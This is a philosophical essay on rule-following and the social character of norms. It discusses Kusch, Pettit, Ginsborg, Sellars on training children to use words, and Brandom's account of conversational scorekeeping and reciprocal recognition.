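Norman Lillegard finds the story of the cube ludicrous. He asks where a Crusoe from birth would get the idea that the cube has a solution. Making each face a single colour might please him, but nothing would make it correct. Kusch compares any notes Crusoe makes in the sand to the scent trails that lead ants back to food. The trails guide the ants, but we don't credit ants with a sense of correct and incorrect.

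In Grant Gillett's version, the mistake has practical consequences. A boy who grows up alone dyes his pots of dried fruit red so that he can find them. Then a change in his brain alters how he sees red. He thinks he has run out of fruit but finds that he hasn't, and when he bleeds an animal he can discover that something has changed. Kusch answers that being surprised about fruit is not the same as thinking you have made a mistake, and that anyone able to work out that his own eyesight had changed would already have the idea of being right or wrong. Kusch's reply shows that the story doesn't explain where an isolated person would get that idea, but it doesn't show that only other people could supply it.

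Michael Esfeld argues against Blackburn that a past self can't answer back. Two people who disagree can press each other until they converge. A person who has been alone all her life can compare what she did yesterday with what she is inclined to do today, but she will always side with today's inclination. Kusch agrees, saying that his family can browbeat him but that he has no idea how he would browbeat his past self.

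Kusch extends the point to people who grew up in communities. Suppose he makes it a rule to go running in the morning. Then relatives visit, or he has a hangover, and he has to decide whether the rule covers that day. If he alone decides, whatever he decides is correct. Kusch says the same about someone who solves a Rubik's cube alone, because she decides what counts as a solution and how many moves she may use.

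Kusch seems to go too far. Suppose someone working alone on a puzzle cube wants each face to be a single colour, then turns it over and finds a red square among the blue ones. She has failed by her own aim, at least until she changes it. Kusch thinks that a rule gets its content only as people apply it, so he would deny that her aim was already definite. But by that reasoning, two people who run together have no definite rule either until they settle the next hard case. Esfeld's point is more limited and harder to answer. It concerns someone who has never disagreed with anyone, so it supports the claim that learning norms requires a community, but it leaves open what a person can do alone once she has learned that she can be wrong.

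### Can a whole community be wrong?

Boghossian's 1989 paper extends the problem of mistakes from the individual to the group. If one person mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, most other people would too, because their eyes are similarly limited in poor light. A community's dispositions are therefore as prone to error as one person's, and they are just as finite. This is a problem for theories such as Paul Horwich's, which hold that people mean by a word whatever it means in their community, and that the community's dispositions fix that meaning.

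Kripke avoids this objection because he doesn't define correctness by communal dispositions. Boghossian raises two others against him. First, the conditions for saying that Jones means addition needn't mention anyone else. It could be enough that Jones has given the sum in reply to most of the questions he has met. Second, as Kloeg reports, even if our practice refers to a community, that shows only that our language isn't solitary, whereas Kripke wanted to show that no language could be. Both objections count against his argument for the existence claim, but neither shows that the claim is false.

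John McDowell argues that the problem of error also arises for anyone who makes agreement the standard of correctness. If a lone person can't talk about being right because whatever seems right to her is right, then a community can't either, because whatever seems right to all its members is right. Donna Summerfield, whom Kusch follows, replies that a community isn't one big individual. Its members can judge each other wrong, so each has a distinction between seeming right and being right. This reply works only if some member disagrees. If everyone in 2100 forgot the exception for century years and wrote the date 29 February, no one would disagree, but they would all be wrong by the rule of the Gregorian calendar.

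McDowell gives the community a role without making agreement the standard of correctness. Like Wittgenstein, he denies that following a rule must involve interpreting it. The walker follows the signpost, rather than merely reacting to it, because her training brought her into a custom. For McDowell, this custom already involves norms and cannot be reduced to matching responses that don't involve them. He therefore supports a form of the existence claim, and also the learning claim if entering a custom requires correction. His position leaves open whether the walker must answer to other people for each turn she takes.

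The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that one can give up the demand for interpretations and still ask what makes standards of correctness possible. Claudine Verheggen tries to address that question without reducing norms to anything simpler. In her view, a person can have a language only if she is aware that she might be mistaken, and she can get that awareness only by communicating with someone else about a world they share. The two needn't mean the same things by their words. This version of the learning claim requires only two people and no shared custom.

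### Pettit on learning to miss a pattern

Pettit imagines creatures like us who can't yet follow rules, and asks how they would come to do so. At first they are sensitive to patterns the way a pigeon is when it learns to peck at triangular doors for food. The pigeon responds to one door after another, but it can't think about triangularity or try to get it right.

The creatures then begin to act together, as human children do between the ages of one and three. To hunt an animal together they must have the same kind of animal in mind, and it helps to have a word for it, say "tigroo". They still have no rule they could break. If two of them disagree about whether a distant animal is a tigroo, they may give up the hunt. Each uses the word for whatever prompts her to say it, so neither can be wrong by her own standard.

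A teacher and a learner assume that they are looking for the same pattern and that both can usually detect it. If they disagree about what an animal is, then something must have gone wrong for one of them, who may be too far away or have poor eyesight. They usually find out which of them is wrong by asking others and going with the majority, but on Pettit's account the majority view is evidence about the animal and doesn't decide what it is. In time they learn to recognise bad conditions without asking others. Even a whole generation can be wrong. Pettit cites a suggestion that people's sensitivity to violet has increased, which would explain why painters began to use the colour only from the 1860s.

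In a note, Pettit concedes that a creature could conceivably do all this alone, though he thinks it unlikely. She would notice that her responses vary, work out what interferes with them, and try to track what she would detect without the interference. His account therefore supports the learning claim as a description of how creatures like us would probably come to follow rules, but not as a claim that they could do so in no other way. If the lone creature is possible, the existence and standing claims are also false.

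### Ginsborg on what comes after 40

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg describes a child who has learned to count by twos from hearing other people do it. She gets to 40 and says "42". When someone asks whether she should have said "43", she is puzzled. She can't explain that she is adding two, and may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", but she insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg accepts that the child regards "42" as fitting what she said before, without deriving this from a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of fit primitive normativity.

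A parrot and a child can both learn to say "green" when they see green things. Ginsborg explains both responses by training and a natural tendency to extend what was learned to new cases, but the child also takes her response to be appropriate. Ginsborg uses this difference to repair the dispositional theory of meaning. On her account, you mean addition by "plus" if you are disposed to give the sum and, each time, to regard your answer as appropriate in light of your earlier ones. If you add 68 and 57, forget to carry, and say 115, your answer is a mistake because it isn't the one you were disposed to regard as appropriate.

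Another child might be equally sure that 43 comes next. Ginsborg says we are entitled to side with the child who says 42, because our intuition that 42 fits doesn't need the support of a neutral argument. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia object that a pattern of responses that people ought to give is still compatible with more than one meaning, and that her theory inherits the problems of other dispositional theories. For example, if Smith regularly forgets to carry and is disposed to regard 28 as the fitting answer to 19 + 19, his sense of fit won't expose his mistake. Ginsborg assumes in this paper that the problem of mistaken dispositions has a solution, and defends that assumption elsewhere.

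If Ginsborg's account works, it undermines the existence and standing claims, because the child's answer can be appropriate without a community that sustains the norm or can hold her to it. It weakens the learning claim less, because the child learned to count by following other people's example and responding to their encouragement and correction. The account doesn't rule out a child who develops the same sense of fit with nobody to correct her, but Ginsborg doesn't describe one.

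## Can training by reward and correction produce a rule-follower?

In Ginsborg's example, a child learns to count by twos from people who encourage and correct her. Food rewards can also teach a pigeon to peck at triangular doors. If the child ends up following a rule and the pigeon doesn't, either the training or the learners must differ. Sellars, who gave the fullest philosophical account of what a trainer does, thought that both the training and the learners differ.

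### Rules for a first language

In a 1954 essay, *Some Reflections on Language Games*, Sellars examined the idea that learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its words. Suppose one rule of English is "say 'red' when you see something red". A child can obey this rule only if she understands it. Because the rule is about a word, she needs a language for talking about English words. If learning that language also means learning to obey its rules, she needs another language to understand those rules, and so on. On this view, a child could never start learning her first language, although a Spanish speaker could learn English from rules written in Spanish.

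The rule would be little help even if she could understand it. Sellars pointed out in 1949, in a remark included in *LRB and SRLG Passages*, that to obey a rule for saying "I see red", a person must already know when he sees red.

Saying that the child merely conforms to the rule avoids the regress, since conforming takes no earlier language, but it doesn't explain how a rule her parents know comes to shape what she says. If she merely conforms, the rule plays no part in explaining why she makes those sounds. A toddler who happens to babble "red" as a fire engine passes also conforms to the rule, and nobody would expect her to get the next fire engine right.

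Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes a possibility between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it. Behaviour is pattern-governed if it shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to behave that way and weakened the tendency to behave otherwise. The learner doesn't have to intend the pattern or know about it. Sellars compares this to the dances of bees. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, explains that scouts dance to direct other bees to food, and that natural selection favoured the dances that worked. The pattern of the dance is therefore no coincidence, even though no bee aims at it. A falling stone also moves regularly, but nothing selected its rate of acceleration, so its fall isn't pattern-governed.

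Human trainers can deliberately shape behavior, as natural selection does without any purpose. Parents smile when their daughter calls a tomato red, and say "no, green" when she calls a lettuce red. She then says "red" partly because of a rule, although only her parents have the rule in mind. This stops the regress, because she can start learning without understanding any rules.

But reinforcement isn't enough to make a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* notes that people also acquire pattern-governed behaviour when they learn bad habits. A boy whose father buys him sweets whenever he screams in the supermarket learns to scream there. The father has reinforced the screaming as effectively as any teacher could, but neither he nor the boy thinks boys ought to scream in supermarkets. The parents who teach "red" have different reasons for reinforcing behaviour.

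### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

In *Language as thought and as communication*, Sellars (1969) distinguished two kinds of rules. A rule of action concerns what someone ought to do, such as keep a promise. To obey it, a person has to know the rule, recognise that it applies now, and be motivated to act on it. A rule of criticism concerns what ought to be the case. Akagi uses two of Sellars's examples, that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour and that people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. A clock can't act, and feeling sympathy isn't an action. But a clock that strikes at ten past is incorrect, whereas a piece of chalk never falls incorrectly. Akagi attributes the clock's correct timing to the combined efforts of its designer, maker and keeper.

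On Sellars's view, a child who looks at a tomato and blurts out "this is red" isn't performing an action. Sellars points out that a person can choose to check the next room for a burglar, but can't choose to believe that one is there. Likewise, the child can't decide to take the tomato to be red, so the rule that covers her remark is a rule of criticism. *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea 2018) states the rule roughly as saying that, other things being equal, English speakers ought to respond to red apples by thinking or saying that they are red.

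A rule of criticism isn't addressed to anyone, but people who accept it can work out what they themselves should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this reasoning for the owner of a dog that ought to come when he calls. A parent could reason in the same way:

1. Children ought to call red things "red".
2. So my daughter ought to call red things "red".
3. She will do so only if I teach her.
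4. So I ought to teach her.

The reasoning starts with what ought to be the case and ends with what the parent ought to do. Sellars writes that "trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's". The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that teaching the girl is this parent's job. Clocks ought to keep time, but that doesn't oblige a passer-by to repair the slow ones.

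When a toddler calls a lettuce red, her remark is incorrect, but she hasn't done anything wrong. If anyone is at fault, it is a parent who neglected to teach her. So a performance can fall short of a norm even when nobody can hold the performer accountable, which seems to count against the standing claim. Its defenders can reply that only rules of action bind anyone, and that a rule of criticism applies to the toddler without binding her, just as it applies to a clock.

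### How a child learns "red"

In Sellars's account, a child makes noises that sound like words before she makes noises that are words. When a one-year-old first says something like "red", her parents call it a word only by courtesy, anticipating what she will be able to do later.

With practice, a learner comes to say "red" when she sees red things and not when she sees green ones. A parrot could learn this too. In a passage that O'Shea quotes, Brandom says the parrot doesn't treat "that's red" as incompatible with "that's green", or as following from "that's scarlet".

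The child therefore has to learn how the word connects with other words and with what she does. Sellars thinks every language requires three kinds of pattern-governed behaviour. Speakers respond to things with words, as when the child sees a tomato and says "red". They move from some words to others, as when she goes from "it's scarlet" to "it's red". And they move from words to action, as when she says "I'll get the red one" and reaches for it. Sellars adds that the combinations speakers avoid are far more important than the ones they produce. If a child readily says that a ball is both red and green all over, her "red" doesn't yet mean what ours does.

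A child who has all these patterns can say that something is red, not just make the noise. But she is still what Sellars calls a fledgling speaker, who conforms to the rules without grasping them. She thinks about balls and tomatoes, while her parents also think about her words.

She then learns to talk about words much as she learned to talk about tomatoes. When her brother calls an orange "red", she tells him it's orange. Later she makes the same mistake, notices, and corrects herself. When she teaches the word to a younger cousin, she can reason as her parents did. Sellars describes someone at this level as a full member of the linguistic community, who can criticise and train other speakers and even herself. She can also set new standards, like a painter who finds "red" too coarse and starts to insist on the difference between crimson and vermilion.

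Sellars warns against taking such a sequence too literally. Children try out words for things and words about words at the same time, and gradually come to master them together.

Even adults don't usually obey rules when they speak or reason. Sellars imagines two men, Jones and Smith. Jones goes straight from "all men are mortal" to "no non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that anyone entitled to the first sentence is entitled to the second, that he is entitled to the first, and that he may therefore state the second. Only Jones has inferred one sentence from the other, while Smith has reasoned about what he is entitled to say. If every inference had to be like Smith's, the regress Boghossian described would return, because Smith's own reasoning contains an inference. Sellars avoids the regress by holding that training enables people to infer without consulting a rule, though they can criticise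 the result.

The child also learns to criticise through training, so her "no, that's orange" might be just another trained noise, like the squawk of a parrot taught to say "wrong" whenever it hears a mistake. Sellars can answer, as he did about "red", that nothing follows for the parrot from its squawk, while the child's criticism can lead her to take back a remark, look again or teach her cousin differently. The difference is plausible, but it is one of degree, and Sellars doesn't say how many such connections a critic needs.

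Training also doesn't settle which rule the child has learned, just as past sums don't rule out quaddition. Sellars says a pattern must include what Wittgenstein calls knowing how to go on. If we choose between the possible rules by appealing to the one her parents had in mind, Kripke's sceptic would ask which rule that was.

### Must the trainer follow rules, and must the pupil be able to train?

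Sellars's account suggests that training produces a rule-follower only if the trainer already acts on rules and the pupil can become a trainer. A dog can't become a trainer, so even if it always comes when its owner calls, it never follows the rule that the owner has in mind.

The trainer condition comes from Sellars's view that rules of criticism depend on rules of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if nobody recognised rules of criticism and acted accordingly, the world would match them only by accident, and talk of rules would be empty. That argument requires some people to act on rules, but it doesn't require one of them to train each learner. The man who learned chess from an old manual had no trainer, although whoever wrote the manual knew the rules. The regress doesn't show that he needed one either, because it shows only that learning can't begin with obeying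 rules. Any process that shapes behaviour without relying on the learner's understanding would avoid the regress.

The physical environment can shape behaviour in this way. According to Sachs's *A cybernetic theory of persons* (2022), Sellars knew the work of the American psychologist Edward Tolman well and drew on it. Tolman concluded from experiments with rats in mazes that rewarded associations couldn't fully explain how the rats learned. He proposed that animals have something like a map of their surroundings, which they test and revise. In *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy* (2022), Koons and Sachs argue that only feedback from the environment corrects the maps of nonhuman animals, whereas people can also correct one another by talking.

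A rat that reaches a dead end can therefore correct its map without a trainer, and a programmer working alone can learn from a crash that her code is broken. But her program will still run if she gives her variables names that only she understands, and a child who calls tomatoes "blue" can still eat them. To learn norms like these, a person needs other people, if only to copy. The trainer condition is therefore more plausible for conventions than for norms whose violations have consequences of their own. Even for conventions, an automated grader may meet the condition indirectly, because the people who build it act on rules even if the grader doesn't.

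Sellars also thought that real "oughts" require a community. He explained moral ones by what people intend as members of a group, which may differ from what they want for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a citizen who intends, as a citizen, that the winners of an election take office, although the prospect horrifies her. A father might teach his daughter to call red things "blick" as a private joke, without thinking that children in general ought to. On Sellars's view, he may have no rule to teach her. Yet if he corrects her when she calls the sky "blick", and she later corrects him, they seem to have a norm for the word, and they form a community of two.

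The pupil condition seems too strong if it requires every rule-follower to be able to train others. A woman whom an illness has left unable to speak, write or gesture might still notice when she thinks of a crimson curtain as purple, and silently correct herself. She couldn't train anyone, but she would seem to follow the rules for colour words as well as before. A defender could say that she still has the understanding a trainer needs and lacks only the means to use it. But then the condition requires only that a rule-follower can recognise performances as correct or incorrect, which is already part of following a norm. Being able to train others matters more to the community, because a language that nobody could pass on would disappear when its speakers died.

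### Who trained the first trainers?

If every rule-follower needed a trainer who already followed rules, there could never have been a first rule-follower. O'Shea thinks Sellars believed his own view had to explain how rule-following evolved.

Perhaps there was no clear first trainer. Latin speakers had descendants who spoke French, but nobody was the first French speaker. Natural selection could have produced patterned calls among our ancestors, as it produced the dances of bees, and the ability to object to a call or teach it could have developed in small steps. Sellars's point that a child's abilities develop together is consistent with this account. But Latin was already a language with norms, so the comparison shows only that a change can be too gradual to have a clear beginning. It doesn't explain how norms could develop where there had been none.

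*Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* (Gauker, 2025) describes an earlier practice from which the first trainers might have come. Gauker argues that speakers use talk about meaning to discipline their language, and that such talk builds on a practice of using words to get things done. Like Pettit's hunters with their word "tigroo", early speakers could have succeeded or failed together before anyone criticised how a word was used. Gauker thinks Sellars neglected this more basic practice and gave no basis for evaluating the moves that speakers make. If Gauker is right, the first trainers needed a way of cooperating that they could improve, but they didn't need trainers of their own.

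Two creatures might also have trained each other. Sachs interprets Sellars using cybernetics, the study of systems that use feedback to control themselves. On this reading, an animal adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings through feedback loops, and a person is a creature that can also coordinate these loops with another creature's. Sachs is explaining what a person is, not how the first people appeared. But if such coordination is enough to make creatures people, neither had to be a trainer before the other.

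According to O'Shea, Sellars answered that norms are logically irreducible but causally reducible. In principle, a scientist could explain every sound and gesture with which the first trainers shaped their children's speech without using the word "ought", but this wouldn't explain what it means to say that children ought to call red things "red". Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas into an account of mutual accountability, also allows for a natural history of how people acquired these abilities. O'Shea considers it an open question whether Sellars's view can be fully naturalistic in this way.

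Each of these answers allows some creatures to become rule-followers without a trainer who already followed rules. If any of them is right, the trainer condition isn't necessary, and at most it describes how people learn now that communities can teach them. A weaker form of the learning claim could still be true, because creatures that cooperate might begin to correct each other before any of them understands a rule. But Sellars's regress doesn't show that they had to begin together, since it applies only to learners who must understand a rule before they can start.

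## How do people hold one another to norms, according to Brandom?

Sellars described how people who already act on rules pass them on to children. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom asks what must be true of a group for its members to have any norms at all. He answers that they must treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, and that this treatment must itself be open to correction. He reaches this answer in the first chapter by rejecting two simpler views, that norms consist of rules people can state and that they consist of regular behaviour.

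### Stated rules and regular behaviour

Brandom uses the term "regulism" for the view that only explicit rules make a performance correct or incorrect. Suppose a library has the rule "no food", and a reader unwraps a cough sweet. Someone has to decide whether the rule covers cough sweets, and that decision can itself be correct or incorrect. On the regulist view, the library then needs another rule about what counts as food. That rule might define food as whatever people swallow for nourishment, but then someone has to decide whether it covers a cough sweet made with honey. Each new rule needs another to govern its application, so the regress never ends. Sellars's regress concerned a child who would have to understand rules before learning to speak, but this one arises even for a librarian who speaks perfect English.

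According to Kiesselbach's *Constructing Commitment* (2012), Brandom traces the difficulty to Immanuel Kant. Kant held that when you make a judgement or form an intention, you bind yourself, so that what you do afterwards can be correct or incorrect in light of it. Brandom keeps this idea but rejects the assumption, which he attributes to Kant, that binding yourself means having an explicit rule in mind. In a footnote, Brandom admits that Kant had warned of the regress.

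Brandom rejects what he calls regularism, the view that a performance is correct if it fits the pattern of what people regularly do. He argues that, as Kripke's sceptic showed, any finite record of behaviour fits many patterns, so regular behaviour can't determine which one people ought to continue. He calls this the gerrymandering problem, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants.

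Brandom concludes that the most basic norms are implicit in what people do, especially in how they respond to one another. If a stranger in a queue stands a few centimetres behind you, you will probably edge forward or glare at him, though neither of you could say exactly how far apart people should stand.

### The hut and the leaf

Brandom imagines a community in which only people who show a certain kind of leaf may enter a particular hut. If someone enters without the leaf, the others beat him with sticks. The norm shows in the beatings, because beating someone is how the others treat his entry as incorrect. They would still be treating such entries as incorrect even if half of the people who entered had no leaf.

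The beating is an external sanction, because an observer could describe it completely without knowing that the community had norms. The observer would only have to say that blows follow certain entries and make them less frequent, just as shocks from an electric fence make cows touch it less often.

In another version of the story, someone who enters the hut without a leaf loses the right to attend a weekly festival. Brandom calls this sanction internal because it is a change in what the offender may do. An observer who recorded only movements might see him dancing with everyone else, and she would miss the punishment unless she knew that he ought not to be there. The norm for the hut therefore makes sense only together with a norm for the festival. That norm may depend on another, for example if people who attend without the right lose their say in where the group camps next.

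Norms also matter when the sanction is a beating. Suppose a guard beats a woman who has the leaf required for entry because he can't see it well at dusk. If entering incorrectly just meant getting beaten, she would have entered incorrectly, and guards could never make a mistake. Replying that guards don't normally beat people who carry the leaf doesn't help, because a regularity in beatings has the same problem as a regularity in entries. The beatings so far fit both "beat anyone without the leaf" and "beat anyone without the leaf until the next eclipse, and anyone with it afterwards".

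Brandom concludes that an entry is incorrect if the person who enters deserves the sanction, whether or not he gets it. Because "deserves" is a normative word, sanctions must themselves be correct or incorrect. Other people can assess the guard, and they can be assessed in turn, which Brandom calls "norms all the way down".

Brandom requires only that people can question any assessment. Similarly, litigants may be able to appeal most court rulings, but the rulings take effect even if nobody appeals. Regulism faced a regress because it required a further rule before anyone could apply the first one correctly, and Brandom's account has no such requirement. It is less clear whether the possibility of questioning an assessment can explain what makes it correct, and Brandom's critics concentrate on that point.

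### Keeping score in a conversation

Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which all players keep score on one another and themselves. The score consists of commitments and entitlements. A commitment makes you responsible for something, such as backing up a claim or keeping a promise, and an entitlement permits you to do something. Brandom calls both normative statuses, and taking someone to have such a status is a normative attitude. Fossen, in *Politicizing Brandom’s Pragmatism*, describes scorekeeping as a practice of holding one another to account, usually without explicit rules.

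You can undertake a commitment without knowing it. Brandom's example is an old British army practice in which a man enlisted by accepting a coin, the Queen's shilling. A man who took the coin from a stranger in a tavern, unaware of what it meant, had undertaken a commitment to serve because taking it entitled others to attribute that commitment to him. He hadn't acknowledged the commitment, because he didn't yet attribute it to himself.

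MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, uses remarks about boysenberries to explain how a claim changes the score. If Tom says that boysenberries are red, Jill will also count him as committed to the claim that they are coloured. If she counts him as entitled to say that they are red, she may take this to entitle him to say that they are edible, unless he is committed to something that rules it out. If he has also said that they are blue, she will count him as committed to both colours and entitled to neither.

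Suppose Ana and Ben are at a concert on a Sunday evening, and Ana says that the last train leaves at 11:40. Ben updates his score by adding this claim to her commitments. He also counts her as entitled to it, because speakers get the benefit of the doubt until someone has a reason to object. He may now repeat the claim on her authority, and he tells her that they can stay until 11.

Then Ben sees a timetable on the wall and says that the last train on Sundays leaves at 10:50. His claim challenges Ana's, because the two claims can't both be true. She is still committed to hers, but Ben no longer counts her as entitled to it, and he takes back his remark about staying. Ana answers that the timetable is last year's and that she looked up tonight's trains this morning. Ben checks the date on the timetable, withdraws his objection and agrees to stay. The table shows the score Ben keeps.

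| Stage | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | Committed and entitled to "the last train leaves at 11:40" | Committed to the same claim and to "we can stay until 11"; entitled to both through Ana |
| After the challenge | Still committed to 11:40, but not entitled to it | Committed to "the last train leaves at 10:50"; entitled to it by the timetable |
| After Ana's answer | Committed to 11:40 and to "the timetable is out of date"; entitled to both | Committed again to 11:40 and to staying until 11; entitled to both through Ana |

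Ana kept a different score. She knew that the timetable was old, so she always counted herself as entitled to say 11:40, and she thought Ben wasn't entitled to his objection. Challenges can be incorrect too. If Ben had asked "how do you know?" after every sentence, Ana could eventually have refused to answer without losing any entitlement.

When Ben did have grounds to object, Ana could also have deferred to someone else, such as a clerk at the station, or withdrawn her claim along with whatever followed from it. Wanderer, in *An I without a You?*, explains that an assertion combines authority with responsibility. Ana gave Ben permission to rely on what she said, and she became responsible for showing, if he appropriately challenged her, that she was entitled to say it.

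MacFarlane points out, however, that his mark-up of the score omits something important, the grounds on which a speaker makes a claim. Suppose Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when someone challenges him, adds that it is red and a Winesap. A scorekeeper who thinks that red Winesaps are ripe will restore Tom's entitlement to the first claim, even if Tom himself sees no connection between the two.

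The same could happen when programmers review code. Suppose the junior programmer copied the structure of her function from another file without thinking about it, but defends it by saying, truthfully, that its two steps must never run separately. Her colleague would give her the same score if this had been her reason all along, although she would then have been following a norm of good design rather than only conforming to it. More questions would probably expose the difference, because she might not know what to do with a third step. But her answers would be evidence of how she thinks, which is not part of the score.

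### Why pairs matter more than the whole group

Brandom calls accounts that compare an individual with a whole community, as Kripke's solution does, "I–we" accounts. He prefers an "I–thou" account, in which the basic relation is between one person and another who keeps score on them. A community is then made up of many such relations.

One of his reasons is that communities as such don't assess anything. If someone says that the community rejects an answer, some of its members must have rejected it, and it matters which ones. People don't consult toddlers about arithmetic, and they give a doctor's opinion more weight than a neighbour's about whether a rash is measles. Deciding whose reactions count requires norms, so an appeal to the community's verdict can't explain where norms come from.

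His other reason is that if "correct" meant "accepted by the community", the whole community could never be wrong, a difficulty McDowell raised. Scorekeepers, however, distinguish what someone takes herself to be committed to from what they think she is really committed to. Suppose Ana waves at a man because she thinks he is her old music teacher, but Ben knows he is a visiting conductor. Ben can say, "She thinks he taught her, but he has never met her." As Kiesselbach explains, words like "he" let people refer to the same thing even if they would draw different conclusions about it. Ben can therefore state both Ana's belief about the man and his own.

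All scorekeepers distinguish between what is correct and what people take to be correct, though they can disagree about which is which. They can apply this distinction to anyone, including themselves, so everyone can be wrong. Suppose everyone at the concert, including Ana and Ben, accepted that the last train left at 11:40. Ana and Ben get to the station at 11:30 and find that it left at 10:30 because of engineering works. Ben can now say that they were all mistaken. But on Brandom's account no perspective is privileged, so Ben could be wrong at the station too.

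The distinction also applies to mistakes that nobody notices at the time. For example, we can already say that people would be wrong if they all wrote the date 29 February in 2100, which is not a leap year. Kiesselbach qualifies such claims in two ways. The person making the claim doesn't share the mistake, so not quite everyone is wrong. Someone else could also say that the community had changed its norm instead of breaking it, and he sees little point in arguing about this unless the community is inconsistent. In 2100 it would be inconsistent if its almanacs still printed the old leap-year rule.

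Kusch's view that a rule gets its content only as people apply it suggests a more serious objection. If he is right, nothing settles a new case before people judge it, so when Ben says what Ana is really committed to, he is only setting his judgement against hers. A third scorekeeper would only add another judgement.

Brandom can reply that Ben is talking about the train, not about his own judgement, and that he is wrong if it has already left. This reply is convincing for trains but less so for the cough sweet in the library, because no fact like the train's departure settles whether a sweet made with honey counts as food. If everyone who used the library were happy to let readers eat such sweets, it would be hard to say what they were all getting wrong.

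### Reciprocal recognition

Scorekeeping, as described so far, lets Ana attribute commitments to Ben without giving him any say. In later work that draws on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, including *Reason in Philosophy* (2009), Brandom also requires reciprocal recognition. You are bound by a norm because you recognise certain people's authority to hold you to it, and they recognise you as someone who can take on commitments and hold others to theirs.

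Brandom uses the example of wanting to be a good chess player. You can choose whose recognition you want. You might be satisfied if anyone who knows the legal moves calls you good, or you might care only about the opinion of the strongest players in the country. But once you have chosen, those people decide whether you are good enough.

Authority over others therefore comes with responsibility to them. Hegel describes a master who demands recognition from a servant without recognising the servant in return. Brandom reads this as a claim to authority without responsibility, and argues that such authority is an illusion. The master makes the servant's recognition worthless by refusing to treat the servant's judgement as counting. In the community with the hut, a guard who beats people for entering without a leaf would have to answer to his victims, among others, if he beat the wrong people.

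Recognition can also extend over time. Brandom compares people who use a concept to judges who have no statutes and must rely on earlier decisions. Each judge has authority over later judges, because they must take her decision into account. She is also responsible to earlier judges, because her decision must make sense in light of theirs. Later judges can accept her ruling as a precedent or reject it as a mistake.

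This partly explains how past corrections bear on new cases. Earlier decisions don't determine the next one on their own, but a judge can't decide as she pleases, because later judges will compare her ruling with those decisions. Kripke's sceptic would reply that the later judges also have only a finite record to go on.

If norms bind only people who recognise one another in this way, a demanding version of the standing claim is true, in which a learner and others must be able to hold one another to account. This would exclude an AI agent that can't question its scores. It would also exclude a one-year-old, although her parents may already treat her as a partner.

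Brandom mainly explains what it is for a norm to bind someone, not how people learn norms, so his account supports the learning claim less directly. The man who learned chess from a manual could become bound by the rules when he joined other players who could challenge his moves. The shipwrecked player isn't clearly an exception either. She recognised the authority of the players at her club, and her commitment to the rules doesn't obviously lapse because they can no longer reach her.

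### The charge of circularity

Brandom says that normative attitudes explain normative statuses, and critics have asked how he can describe these attitudes. If he describes them without normative terms, as dispositions to hit people or turn them away, they fit infinitely many norms. This is the gerrymandering problem, and Hattiangadi doubts that Brandom has solved it. If Brandom instead requires the attitudes to be correct, he relies on the idea he was supposed to explain. Gideon Rosen compares this to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if someone correctly attributes it to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't explain what makes the painting a Vermeer.

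In reply, Kiesselbach argues that the circle is in the practice, not in the explanation of it. A dollar note is valuable because many people will exchange goods for it, and its value makes it appropriate for each of them to accept it. One person's attitude isn't enough to give a thing its value. Someone who says that a new Rolls-Royce is worth only 1,000 dollars is wrong, even if he would never pay more for one. Nobody has to punish mistakes like this, because other people usually profit from them. Kiesselbach therefore thinks that norms probably began with the danger of loss, whereas Brandom supposes that they began with sanctions.

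Kiesselbach argues that when someone describes a market using words like "worth", her statements express her own attitudes and so belong to the practice she is describing. Suppose an economist sincerely says that a dollar is worth one loaf of bread when everyone else would give two loaves for it. Traders will rush to buy her dollars for one loaf each, and she can't reasonably refuse by saying that she was only describing the market.

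People can also help to make a claim about meaning true by asserting it. In another of Kiesselbach's examples, a customer orders water and the waiter brings tea, because he uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99 per cent H2O. The customer tells him that in a restaurant "water" means clear H2O. If he goes along with her, the word now means that between them. Likewise, when people say that 1004 doesn't come after 1000 in the teacher's series, they help to sustain the practice that makes 1004 incorrect.

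Kiesselbach acknowledges that this changes the question from how anyone can be bound by a norm to what people do when they say that someone is bound by one. This will not satisfy critics who wanted Brandom to build norms out of non-normative facts. The comparison with money also fits only part of Brandom's view, because it shows how people's attitudes could create a normative status but not how everyone could be wrong about it. One trader can misjudge what a dollar will buy, but all the traders in a market can hardly be wrong about what it buys there today.

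Fossen also thinks that people can say what someone is really committed to only from within a practice. On his reading, disagreement about commitments is part of social life, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to settle it. But people don't have to accept whatever their community does, and they can criticise a practice as farcical, meaning that people only act as if it created real commitments and entitlements. For example, a council might invite residents to object to a new road after signing the contract to build it. Residents who call the consultation a sham can appeal to the council's other commitments. They can do this without defining norms in non-normative terms, but whether Brandom has explained norms remains an open question.

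### Assessing someone and speaking to them

In a passage that Wanderer quotes, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas complains that Brandom's scorekeepers interpret a speaker's claims like a public assessing him, rather than like people he is addressing and expects an answer from. A journalist could keep score in this way by listing everything a minister has promised and marking the promises he has broken, without ever speaking to him.

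Brandom accepted this description of his model. He calls it an "I–thou" account, but "I" and "thou" stand only for the perspectives of acknowledging a commitment and attributing one. People could take part in the basic practice without a word for "you". According to Wanderer, even acknowledging your own commitments largely consists of keeping score on yourself. For example, a pilot could observe herself pulling back on the controls and so learn to attribute to herself a commitment to pull back on them.

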